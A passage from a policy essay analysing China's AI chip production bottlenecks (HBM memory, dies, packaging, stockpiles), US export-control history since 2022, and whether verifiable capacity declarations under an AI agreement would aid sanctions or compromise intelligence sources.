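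So far the country uses only what it makes each month. Suppose it also has 2.64 million HBM stacks in a warehouse. It can then run its packaging lines at full capacity and finish 180,000 chips a month. This uses 1.44 million stacks a month, 440,000 of them from the warehouse, so the stock lasts six months.

A 10% cut in HBM production now has no effect on chip output at first, but the warehouse empties about a month sooner, and the country finishes 1.68 million chips over the year instead of 1.83 million. A 10% cut in packaging immediately lowers output by 18,000 chips a month, but the unused memory stays in the warehouse and the country packages it later, so it still finishes 1.83 million chips by the end of the year.

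An official who knew the monthly output of each stage but not the stock would correctly predict the year's loss from the HBM cut, but would expect the loss to begin in the first month. After three months without change, the official might decide that the control had failed.

Spare dies also accumulate. In the original example, the foundries make 230,000 more dies each month than the country can use. After ten months, the country would have enough dies in store to keep producing at the same rate for another nine months, even if every foundry closed.

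China's recent production has depended heavily on stocks like these. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei got more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in breach of the export controls, and that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad. Samsung supplied 7 million of these stacks in the month between the announcement of the American memory controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline.

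### What the other figures would reveal

A quarterly count of finished chips would show whether China's output was growing, and a breakdown by model would also let analysts estimate how much foreign memory was left. The research group Epoch AI matches each current model of Huawei's AI chip, the Ascend, to a source of memory. The 910C uses older HBM, much of it from the Korean stockpile. The 950PR probably uses a slower, cheaper kind of memory that China already makes in quantity. The 950DT needs newer HBM, which Huawei has to get from new Chinese production lines or from smugglers.

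Yield is only one percentage, but it would give away quite a lot. A large die is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of dies that work is

Y = e<sup>−DA</sup>

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimetres with a 70% yield, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei reduced its Ascend dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres between the 910C and the 950, which in this example would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

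An analyst who knew the yield of one chip could estimate the yield of others made on the same process. The estimate would be rough, partly because designers can often use a die with a few broken circuits. A series of yields would also show whether a plant was improving, or whether losing access to foreign servicing had set it back.

A declaration of wafer starts for each process would show how much foundry capacity China could switch to AI chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's capacity for the advanced processes used for both Ascend AI chips and phone processors would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and their baseline forecast for Ascend dies uses at most 20,000 of those. If they are about right, a small cut in SMIC's output would not reduce the number of AI chips, because SMIC could make fewer phone processors instead. Parties to an AI agreement would also want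 this figure, because it would show how quickly China could expand AI chip production if it left.

A list of tools by maker would show which suppliers a country relies on. One example is the machines that etch the tiny vertical holes that carry signals between the layers of stacked chips. Epoch AI reports that export controls cover the machines sold by Lam Research, an American company, but not those sold by Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one. If China declared that 30 of its 40 machines for this step came from Tokyo Electron, US officials would know which company and government to approach.

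Even the plants' names and addresses would be useful to a sanctioning state. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that dozens of plants reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei and are obvious candidates for the Entity List. Feith, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, wants tighter controls. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's plants belong to a growing network of shell companies. A declaration that inspectors could use would have to identify which plants make AI chips.

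Declared stocks of spare parts would show how soon a refusal to sell more would disrupt production. A plant that uses ten vacuum pumps a month and has 120 in store can run for a year without its supplier. If it has only 20, it can run for two months, which is probably too little time to qualify a replacement.

### Declaring only the total

China could avoid most of this by declaring a single number, which in the worked example would be 125,000 chips a month. Nobody could tell from that figure alone whether memory, packaging or processor dies had limited production.

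A series of totals would reveal a little more. If output fell some months after a supplier stopped selling to China, analysts might connect the two, because they have estimates of how long chips take to make. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing the chip that uses it. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months from starting a processor wafer to finishing a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes. But many other things can change output over eight months, so the connection would be a guess.

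A single total is easy to falsify. Suppose the country declares 100,000 chips a month and hides the other 25,000. If it declares only the total, it has to invent just one number, but if it also declares the output of each stage, it has to explain where another 50,000 working dies and 200,000 HBM stacks went. It could say that the memory went to other customers or failed its tests, but inspectors could ask for the customers' names or to see the scrap. It could instead understate its memory output by 20%, but then the memory plant's tools, wafer purchases and accounts would have to fit the lower figure.

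Outside analysts already make this kind of comparison. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that the group calculates how many components its chip estimates imply and compares that number with estimates of supply. A large mismatch would suggest that at least one of the estimates was wrong.

The useful check compares the components used with the components made, but it also reveals the binding stage. In the example, it shows a surplus of 230,000 dies a month and no surplus of memory, so a sanctioning state would learn that memory is in short supply. The country could hide this by declaring only the components that went into finished chips, 250,000 dies and 1,000,000 memory stacks, and leaving out how many the plants made. Those figures would be no use as a check, because anyone who knew the total number of finished chips could have calculated them.

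### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Outsiders can estimate some companies' chip sales fairly well. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's by dividing its reported revenue by the likely prices of its chips. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive disclosed. For the previous generation, Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million chips, and the disclosed figure was 4 million. So one can expect an error of about 10 or 15% for a company that publishes detailed accounts.

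Public estimates for Huawei have differed by much more. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later, Patel and colleagues used a model of Huawei's die and memory supplies to forecast 805,000, and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

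Later data favoured the higher estimate. The market research firm IDC put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Epoch AI gives 800,000. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI builds its Huawei figures from other analysts' estimates and IDC may have used some of the same sources as SemiAnalysis.

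Part of the gap may come from how Chinese production is defined. Kessler was referring to what Huawei could make, and many of the Ascends it shipped in 2025 contained TSMC dies and Korean memory. If he meant only what Chinese plants could produce on their own, his figure might be less wrong than it appears. A declaration would have to specify whether a chip with a foreign processor and foreign memory counts as Chinese production.

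The US government may have better estimates that it keeps secret, but it has made few public. When Kessler (2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*) asked a House committee for more enforcement staff in July 2026, his prepared testimony included no estimate of Chinese chip output.

Estimates for 2026 differ more, even among private analysts. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026. They thought Chinese memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million, made up as follows:

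- 750,000 950PRs with the slower memory
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or previously smuggled HBM
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM

The 950PR accounts for the largest part of the difference. Patel and colleagues had considered that Huawei might use slower memory, but thought such memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of running a model in which memory speed matters less, and was mass-producing it by early 2026. An accurate declaration of China's HBM capacity in 2025 would not have revealed this plan, and an American official relying on the declaration could have underestimated Huawei's output by hundreds of thousands of chips.

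Two other forecasts are lower than Epoch AI's. In *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*, DIGITIMES forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei. 3DTested reports that JP Morgan's analysts expected Huawei to get 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese producers, not counting any from TSMC.

| Source | Date | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
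|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | Ascends Huawei could make | 200,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Ascends, from a model of dies and memory | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
| JP Morgan, in 3DTested | 2025 | Large dies from Chinese producers | 600,000–650,000 | 800,000–850,000 |
| IDC, in The Decoder | 2026 | Ascends shipped | 812,000 | – |
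| DIGITIMES | 2026 | High-end chips shipped | – | Over 1.06 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Ascends made; 2026 modelled by memory source | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

How much this spread matters depends on what the estimates are used for. An American official who wants to know how far behind China is already has a usable answer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and at most 6% even at the extremes of its uncertainty. Feith cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much as the United States.

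Under an agreement that limits computing, the difference between 1.1 million chips and 1.5 million would be very important, because the missing 400,000 could fill several large secret data centres. The public estimates also rely a good deal on sales, supplier accounts and leaks, and might miss a plant that made chips only for the Chinese government. A declaration that inspectors could check would therefore add much more to verification than to Washington's general picture of China's progress.

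The figures for China's other chip designers are rougher. IDC counted 1.65 million AI chips shipped by Chinese companies in 2025. DIGITIMES expects shipments to grow by 136% in 2026, which implies only about 900,000 in 2025. The two firms probably disagree about which chips are advanced enough to include, so any declaration would need to define which chips it covers.

### Memory

Analysts mostly agree that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits China's output of the best AI chips. Patel and colleagues see a sign of this in trade negotiations, where Beijing asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. American officials would hardly be surprised if China declared that memory was the stage limiting its production.

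A sanctioning state would learn more from the quantities. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM implies about 960,000 stacks, at four per chip. The two estimates are not directly comparable because Epoch AI's covers only memory that reaches finished Huawei chips within the year.

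Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT would increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. It assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Monthly wafer figures from CXMT would remove most of this uncertainty.

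The size of the remaining stockpile is also hard to estimate. Epoch AI starts with 13 million stacks, assumes that 80% went to Huawei, and subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025. This leaves enough for 280,000 910Cs at the start of 2026, not counting the HBM smuggled in during 2025. Assuming 70% instead leaves enough for only 150,000. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects this to happen in 2026. An error of a few months is reasonable for an outside estimate, but it matters to an official waiting to see whether a control works.

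Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled HBM highly speculative. Epoch attributes unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors to sales of restricted memory, then converts that revenue into a quantity of memory at an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte. The revenue may have been high for other reasons.

It is not even clear who makes the HBM in Huawei's newest chips. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November 2026, but that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate unless Chinese production is further along than it appears from outside.

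If CXMT made Huawei's HBM, BIS could try to restrict CXMT's access to tools. If smugglers brought the memory in, BIS would do better to investigate distributors, and new controls on CXMT would do little to reduce Huawei's current output. A declaration of HBM by source would show American officials which was the case. This is probably the clearest case in which the first premise of the argument against declarations is true.

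### Processor dies and packaging

Outside estimates agree on finished chips but differ widely on processor dies. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to make nearly 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs, with two dies each, and almost 500,000 910Bs, with one. JP Morgan estimated Chinese production at 600,000 to 650,000 dies, about a quarter as many. Elsewhere in their report, Patel and colleagues write that available dies could have supported 1.175 million Ascends in 2025, which does not fit their first figure very well.

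Estimates of die output can differ this much while estimates of finished chips remain similar, because memory limited production. An analyst who overestimates SMIC's output by a million dies will still get the number of Ascends about right, since there would have been no HBM for the extra dies. But if China solved its memory shortage, Huawei's output would depend much more on how many good dies it had, and the error would matter. A declaration of dies made and dies in stock would show how quickly production could rise.

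Public estimates of packaging capacity are even weaker. China has large, experienced assembly companies, including JCET and Tongfu, so packaging may not be a serious constraint. Epoch AI assumes it isn't one in its forecasts through 2028, and says that if packaging or processor dies ran short before memory did, its figures would be upper limits on what China could make from its own supplies. Declared packaging throughput would therefore be new information, but officials could use it to reduce output only if packaging was close to becoming the stage that limits production.

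### Tools and spare parts

Toolmakers' financial reports give outsiders a partial view of what Chinese plants have installed. Besi, a Dutch company that makes machines for bonding stacked dies, reports its sales to China every quarter. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers accounted for 45% of those sales in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first six months of the year. That suggests Chinese companies were preparing to stack more chips, but it does not show which plants bought the machines or whether the machines were for AI chips.

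There is almost no information about other tools. EV Group, the Austrian company that makes the wafer bonders Huawei's plans for stacked processors depend on most, is privately owned and publishes no accounts. Stockpiling also makes purchases a poor guide to which machines are running, since a machine that China bought in 2024 may still be in its crate. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools that year, when it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List.

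None of the estimates discussed here includes the number of spare parts in Chinese plants. Foreign suppliers know how many parts they have shipped, but not how many a plant has used, copied or bought elsewhere. A declaration of spare parts would therefore give American officials almost entirely new information, and it would show them which parts, if withheld, would stop production soonest.

China could probably leave spare parts out of a declaration without making it much harder to verify. Stocks of spare parts help show how long a plant could run without its suppliers, which inspectors do not need to know to check how many chips it made last quarter. Tools are harder to leave out, because the number and type of machines help inspectors judge whether the plant could have made more than it reported. Inspectors might need to know only what each machine does and how fast it works. The maker's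 name, which a sanctioning state would most like to have, adds little to that judgment, although inspectors on site could usually read it on the machine.

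## How knowledge of Chinese chipmaking has been turned into restrictions

A Chinese declaration would give American officials new information about memory, processor dies and spare parts. The record since October 2022 partly shows whether they could use that information to make the controls more effective. For most of the major restrictions, it shows roughly what officials learned, where they learned it and how long they took to act.

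### Naming the plants

The end-use controls of October 2022 depended on suppliers knowing which Chinese plants made advanced chips. An order for ordinary equipment might not reveal this, and exporters asked the US government to publish the plants' names. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in October 2023 that it supported the idea. In December 2024 it put a number of the plants on the Entity List, giving the exporters' requests as a reason.

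This is good evidence for the second premise, because a capacity declaration that inspectors could use would contain the names the exporters wanted. It is less clear that BIS lacked those names. The agency may have known some of the plants but been unwilling to reveal how. Even then, a declaration would have helped by giving BIS a source it could cite openly.

BIS also learned about the machines themselves, mostly from the companies that sell or use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) reports 43 public comments on the equipment part of the first rules. One commenter pointed out that BIS had restricted machines that deposit cobalt by electroplating but had left out "electroless" machines, which can do the same job. BIS added them in October 2023, a year after the original rule. Another commenter noted that an entry on tungsten covered equipment that plants had used for more than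 two decades to make much older kinds of chip. BIS rewrote that entry more precisely, which probably loosened the control.

A third commenter warned that Chinese foundries might resell whole production lines to makers of military products. BIS answered that equipment suppliers usually have staff on site, and that some licences require a Chinese import certificate. If suppliers' engineers are one of Washington's better sources of information on Chinese plants, that information will become poorer as China replaces foreign machines with its own. A declaration would then be more useful to American officials than it is today.

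The effect of the early controls is hard to isolate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says that the controls significantly reduced China's ability to make advanced AI chips at home, but the agency is judging its own work. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from November 2025 that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei priority. That fits the agency's claim, but it does not show how much of the shortage came from restrictions based on knowledge of particular plants and how much from banning the best machines for everyone in China.

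### The December 2024 package

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. BIS wrote that there was "substantial open source and unclassified information" about China's response to the earlier controls, such as building extra facilities and funding its own toolmakers. Officials may have had classified information too, but they evidently thought the public record was enough to justify the new restrictions.

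The memory control came surprisingly late. In October 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip that combined HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. It therefore knew that HBM was a sign of an AI chip, yet suppliers could keep selling the memory to China for another 14 months. Perhaps officials did not realise how little HBM China could make. They would have learned this from a declaration of Chinese memory capacity, and might then have introduced the control sooner. Or they may have known but hesitated for other reasons, such as the sales South Korean companies would lose.

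BIS then gave suppliers until 31 December to comply, and that month Samsung shipped more than half of the HBM that China is thought to have obtained from abroad. The control has probably worked, since China is now short of memory, but the stockpile delayed the shortage by a year or more. The month's notice may have weakened the control more than any gap in American knowledge did.

### TSMC dies in Huawei processors

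Missing information hurt Washington most in a case involving chips made in Taiwan. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had TSMC make chips that later turned up in Huawei's AI processors, as the journalist Alexandra Alper reported. *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and says that Huawei obtained millions of dies this way in 2023 and 2024.

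The Bureau of Industry and Security explains why a foundry might miss such a scheme. Its 2023 guidance drew attention to chips with more than 50 billion transistors, but some chips with fewer also exceed the legal performance limit. A customer could also order dies below that number and have another company package them together. Two dies of 40 billion transistors each would make a processor of 80 billion, but the foundry would see only the order for the smaller dies. Contracts may forbid the foundry from studying a customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from the file anyway.

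BIS says it decided "over the past year" that the rules needed changing, and it published new ones in January 2025, so the delay was about a year at most. By then, SemiAnalysis estimates, Huawei had enough TSMC dies for about 1.45 million of its 910C chips, and no export rule could recover those dies.

The new rule, known as the foundry due diligence rule, reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a logic chip on a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, it must presume that the result is a restricted AI chip. There were three ways to overcome the presumption:

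- The US government has approved or authorised the chip's designer.
- The foundry verifies the chip itself.
- An approved packaging company packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.

BIS preferred these tests because a foundry knows which process it is using and can learn the transistor count from the packaging company. Foundries also have to file quarterly reports. In a parallel rule, BIS put 14 organisations in China and two in Singapore on the Entity List.

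BIS made customers it had not vetted show that their chips were harmless, instead of finding out which of TSMC's customers were working for Huawei and restricting those. This matters for the argument about declarations because a sanctioning state that lacks information can often do the same, though this inconveniences many innocent companies. Better information would then make the controls narrower and cheaper to run, but perhaps only slightly more effective.

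A Chinese declaration of domestic capacity would not have exposed the Sophgo orders, because the dies came from Taiwan. Only a declaration that included the origin of the dies in finished chips would have exposed them, and a government would be unlikely to volunteer that if its companies were breaking another country's export law.

### Eighteen months of doubt

The foundry rule was soon weakened by a legal gap rather than by any problem with intelligence. It specified which chips foundries should presume to be restricted, but the worldwide licence requirement for those chips came from another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that regulation. A foundry could then argue that it was free to ship advanced dies to an unknown designer in, say, Malaysia.

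In a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the change had recreated the conditions under which Huawei had obtained its TSMC dies. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published the letter in July 2026. BIS had issued guidance on 31 May that closed a different gap, and its further guidance on 17 June again left out the foundries. The June file's name at first included "fdd", the abbreviation for the foundry rule, but BIS later renamed the file. Warren also cited a Politico report that the Commerce Department had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers. If the report is right, officials knew about the gap and had at least considered a remedy.

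John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked BIS in August to confirm that the rule was in force. His account is a little milder than Warren's. He called the situation ambiguous and thought many companies were already acting as if they still needed licences, so the number of chips that got through is uncertain. The committee has separately found that Chinese firms use shell companies to evade foundries' checks, which would be a problem even if the rule were fully enforced.

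BIS finally acted in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to AI chips. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern can no longer rely on checks by the foundry or the packaging company to overcome the presumption. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. All of these designers can now overcome it only by being approved or authorised themselves. Morrison Foerster notes that the location of the designer's ultimate parent company also counts, so a Chinese company cannot escape the rule by opening an office elsewhere.

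The Commerce rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to stay below the transistor limit. Moolenaar said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been using such loopholes "for years". The rule is barely two weeks old, so it is too early to measure its effect.

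Embarrassment seems to have finally moved the government to act. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Senior members of both parties had publicly described the foundry gap months earlier, so they would have learned nothing new about it from a Chinese declaration.

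### SMIC's helpers and the affiliates rule

In September 2025 BIS restricted several Chinese companies that it believed had helped SMIC get controlled equipment, according to TTNews' *US Tightens Export Controls on Chinese Subsidiaries*. The best-documented effect was a protest from China's commerce ministry that the measures came just before the two countries were due to hold trade talks in Spain. It is unclear whether SMIC went without any machines as a result of the restrictions.

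BIS needed information here, because it cannot list a go-between it doesn't know about. A declaration of installed tools could have helped it look for go-betweens. If a toolmaker has sold SMIC 20 machines of a certain type and SMIC declares 26, the other six must have come through somebody else, and their serial numbers might show who first bought them.

Later that month BIS tried a broader approach. Under its affiliates rule, any company at least 50% owned by a firm on the Entity List would face the same restrictions as its owner. Like the foundry rule, this replaced much of the investigation with a general presumption. BIS would no longer have to find and list each subsidiary, since exporters would have to find out who owned their customers.

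The affiliates rule lasted about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027, about four weeks after Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami. Washington can evidently suspend a control when it wants to, regardless of what it knows about Chinese companies.

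### The H200 decision

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case. In this case, information about Chinese chipmaking seems to have pushed the government towards allowing more sales.

The evidence is second-hand, because the Select Committee on the CCP quotes a December 2025 Bloomberg report that relied on an unnamed person. According to that report, White House officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system built from Ascend chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72 system. They also considered estimates that Huawei's capacity to make the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. Presumably they reasoned that withholding American chips would achieve little if China could soon make plenty of its own.

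Moolenaar objected that the Huawei system needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's. In his view, a country's total computing power matters most, and by that standard the number of chips is crucial. Three million 910Cs would fill about 7,800 CloudMatrix systems at 384 chips each, but the 430,000 that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only about 1,100.

The reported estimate was therefore probably much too high, though capacity is not the same as output, and a memory shortage could explain part of the gap. Kessler's figure of 200,000 Ascends for 2025 had probably been much too low. Each number suited the policy at the time. The low one could be cited as evidence that the controls were working, and the high one as evidence that selling H200s would do little harm. An inspected declaration would have made either figure harder to use in this way.

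A declaration that put Huawei's output well below a few million would also have weakened one argument for letting China buy H200s, while a declaration of high output would have strengthened it. So the second premise is too simple, because disclosure can lead to looser controls as well as tighter ones, depending on the output disclosed.

Huawei's statements cannot replace inspection. Moolenaar says in his letter that the company has been quick to present the 910C as a real competitor to Nvidia's chips. But in the headline of the Reuters article he cites, Huawei's chief executive says the United States is exaggerating the company's achievements. Moolenaar asked for a briefing on the evidence behind the H200 decision by 15 January 2026, the day the new policy appeared in the Federal Register.

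### What limits further tightening

Knowing where China is vulnerable does not help much if the supplier is in a country that refuses to cooperate. One commenter on the 2022 rules told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that no ally had imposed similar end-use controls on its own citizens. In response, BIS adjusted its restrictions on Americans who work for companies based in closely allied countries. It also introduced equipment controls before they had been agreed to by the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that coordinates export control lists.

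The same difficulty arose over lithography in 2026. In April, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) cited reports that ASML planned to start shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year. The plan was already public. In his letter, Moolenaar (2026) asked the State Department to press the Dutch government, and wanted the foreign direct product rule to cover shipments to advanced Chinese plants "whether or not the Dutch government acts". He warned that the sales would be harder to reverse once the first machines had arrived.

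The United States can coerce allies to some extent, but doing so imposes costs on them. Under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter licensing. 이 reports concern in South Korea about lost business at Samsung's foundry and at Korean packaging companies. Six of the 24 packaging companies on the American approved list are Korean, and they had been handling chips for smaller designers who lacked approval.

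Toolmakers sell so much to China that concern for their revenue also limits restrictions. American suppliers have argued since 2022 that controls encourage foreign companies to avoid American parts. BIS responded to the complaint by considering, when it reviews licences, how easily a buyer could replace the item. A declaration listing the equipment in Chinese plants might support the suppliers' argument if it showed that China could already replace what they sell.

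BIS also has to administer the rules it writes, and Kessler has already asked for more enforcement staff. When the affiliates rule came out, the trade lawyer Doug Jacobson told TTNews that encouraging exporters to apply for a licence whenever they were unsure who owned a customer would make things "much more challenging for the agency". More facts about Chinese plants could save BIS some investigation, but could equally give it more leads than its staff can follow.

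Congress can push for stricter rules. Moolenaar is promoting the SCALE Act, a bill he says would create "a clear export control standard" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Penalties might also make companies more careful. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more over the Huawei dies. In his December 2025 letter, Moolenaar credits the Commerce Department with "holding TSMC accountable", but he cites only that report of a possible fine.

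Even a control with everyone's support may take a long time to work if the target has stocked up, as CXMT reportedly did with tools in 2024. A declaration that revealed the stockpile could directly help a sanctioning state. An official who knew that a plant had enough uninstalled machines for four years would see little point in fighting an ally over new sales, and would instead look to restrict something the plant was about to run out of.

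### How often information was missing

The cases can be sorted by what stood in the way of a restriction, although some of these judgements are uncertain.

| Case | Main obstacle | Would a Chinese capacity declaration have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced plants, 2022–2024 | Names that exporters could use | Yes |
| Cobalt machines, 2022–2023 | Technical knowledge | Probably not |
| HBM, 2023–2024 | Unclear | Perhaps, by showing how little China could make |
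| TSMC dies, 2023–2025 | Who the real customer was | Only if it gave the dies' origin |
| Foundry rule, 2025–2026 | Political will | No |
| SMIC's helpers, 2025 | Who the go-betweens were | Perhaps, if it listed tools |
| Affiliates rule, since 2025 | Political will | No |
| H200 sales, 2026 | Political will and doubtful estimates | Yes, if it showed low output |
| Dutch lithography, 2026 | Allied consent | No |

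The main obstacle to tighter controls was a lack of information in four of the nine cases, and a lack of political will or allied consent in four, counting the H200. An ordinary declaration of capacity would clearly have helped advocates of tighter controls in only two cases. On this record, Chinese officials would be wrong to assume that Washington would turn every disclosed weakness into a restriction.

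China would still have some reason to worry about disclosure, because the record leaves out weaknesses that nobody in Washington has noticed. If a Chinese foundry depends on an obscure pump from a single foreign supplier and no American official knows it, nobody in Washington will have proposed or debated restricting the pump. A declaration could reveal many such parts at once. Some might come from American companies with few other customers in China and little influence in Congress, and BIS could restrict those without asking any ally.

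## Why the United States guards the intelligence behind its controls

The intelligence that helps Washington decide which Chinese plants to restrict would also help it catch a false declaration. If China declared too few AI chips, American officials would have to say they believed the number was higher, and other governments would ask why. To answer convincingly, the officials might have to reveal enough about their source to lose it. BIS might be relying on the same source to decide whom to put on the Entity List, so challenging a declaration to enforce an agreement could also weaken the controls.

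Intelligence agencies use the phrase "sources and methods" for the people, intercepts and techniques through which they obtain information. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson describe how disclosure destroys them. If a government quotes an intercepted phone call, the target changes its phones. An exposed human source may go to prison or be killed. A published satellite photograph shows the target which site to cover or move.

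A government that challenges a declaration can withhold four different things:

| What it can withhold | Example | What China would learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate | China made 150,000 AI chips in March | Whether the United States believes the declaration |
| The margin of error | Give or take 30,000 | How big a lie might go unnoticed |
| The evidence | A plant's internal production report | Which document leaked |
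| How it got the evidence | An engineer copied the report | Whom to arrest |

Even if a government discloses only its estimate, the estimate may reveal something about the intelligence behind it. A figure as precise as 151,340 suggests that somebody has seen the plant's records, whereas many kinds of evidence could lead to a figure of 150,000. The margin of error is sensitive too. China would infer from a margin of 2,000 that the Americans had very good access, and from a margin of 60,000 that it could probably hide tens of thousands of chips.

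### What Washington keeps secret now

A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on the Entity List. It needs "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe that an organisation is acting, or might act, against American security or foreign policy interests. BIS does not have to publish those facts. Its public notice usually gives the reason in a sentence or two, for example that a company obtained American goods for China's military. A listed company can ask BIS to remove it, but may have to answer an accusation without seeing the evidence.

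American law also keeps export licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Congressional committees can ask to see them. An application might name a Chinese plant, the machine it would receive and the process it would use the machine for, all of which would help in checking a declaration.

Other information comes from companies that expect BIS to keep it private, such as the foundries that file quarterly reports. Carnegie and Carson treat company data as a second kind of sensitive information, because competitors can exploit it. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to share its shipyards' input costs with the European Union, saying that disclosure would hurt the shipyards. The EU could not tell whether this was true or whether South Korea was hiding a violation.

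Carnegie and Carson think a government usually loses little by revealing data about a foreign company. Germany could publish a Chinese company's profits, for example, without harming German firms. This is less true of chips, because much of what American officials know about a Chinese foundry may come from the foundry's American, Dutch or Japanese suppliers. If the officials announced how many etching machines a plant was running, its managers could probably guess which supplier had disclosed the number, and might buy elsewhere next time.

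US officials also keep secrets from one another. Carnegie, in *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, discusses a report that the United States had penetrated Russia's power grid, and suggests that officials may have kept details from President Trump, fearing he would reveal them. Diplomats who had to challenge a Chinese declaration might likewise not know where their own number came from.

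### Two companies that went to court

Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 over allegations of forced labour. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the usual court review, so the judges could consider little more than whether BIS had clearly exceeded its legal powers. In 2022 an appeals court refused to suspend the listing, and BIS never had to prove the allegations in court.

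The phone maker Xiaomi did better in 2021, because it was challenging a different list. The Defense Department had named it as a company tied to the Chinese military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. That list had no such exemption, so the department had to give the court its reasons, which were mainly Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. The judge pointed out that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, and suspended the designation. Two months later the department agreed to drop it.

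The Defense Department may have had better evidence that it was unwilling to show, or it may have had none. Nobody outside the government could tell which. Other countries would have the same difficulty if Washington accused China of a false declaration but withheld its evidence.

### The disclosure dilemma

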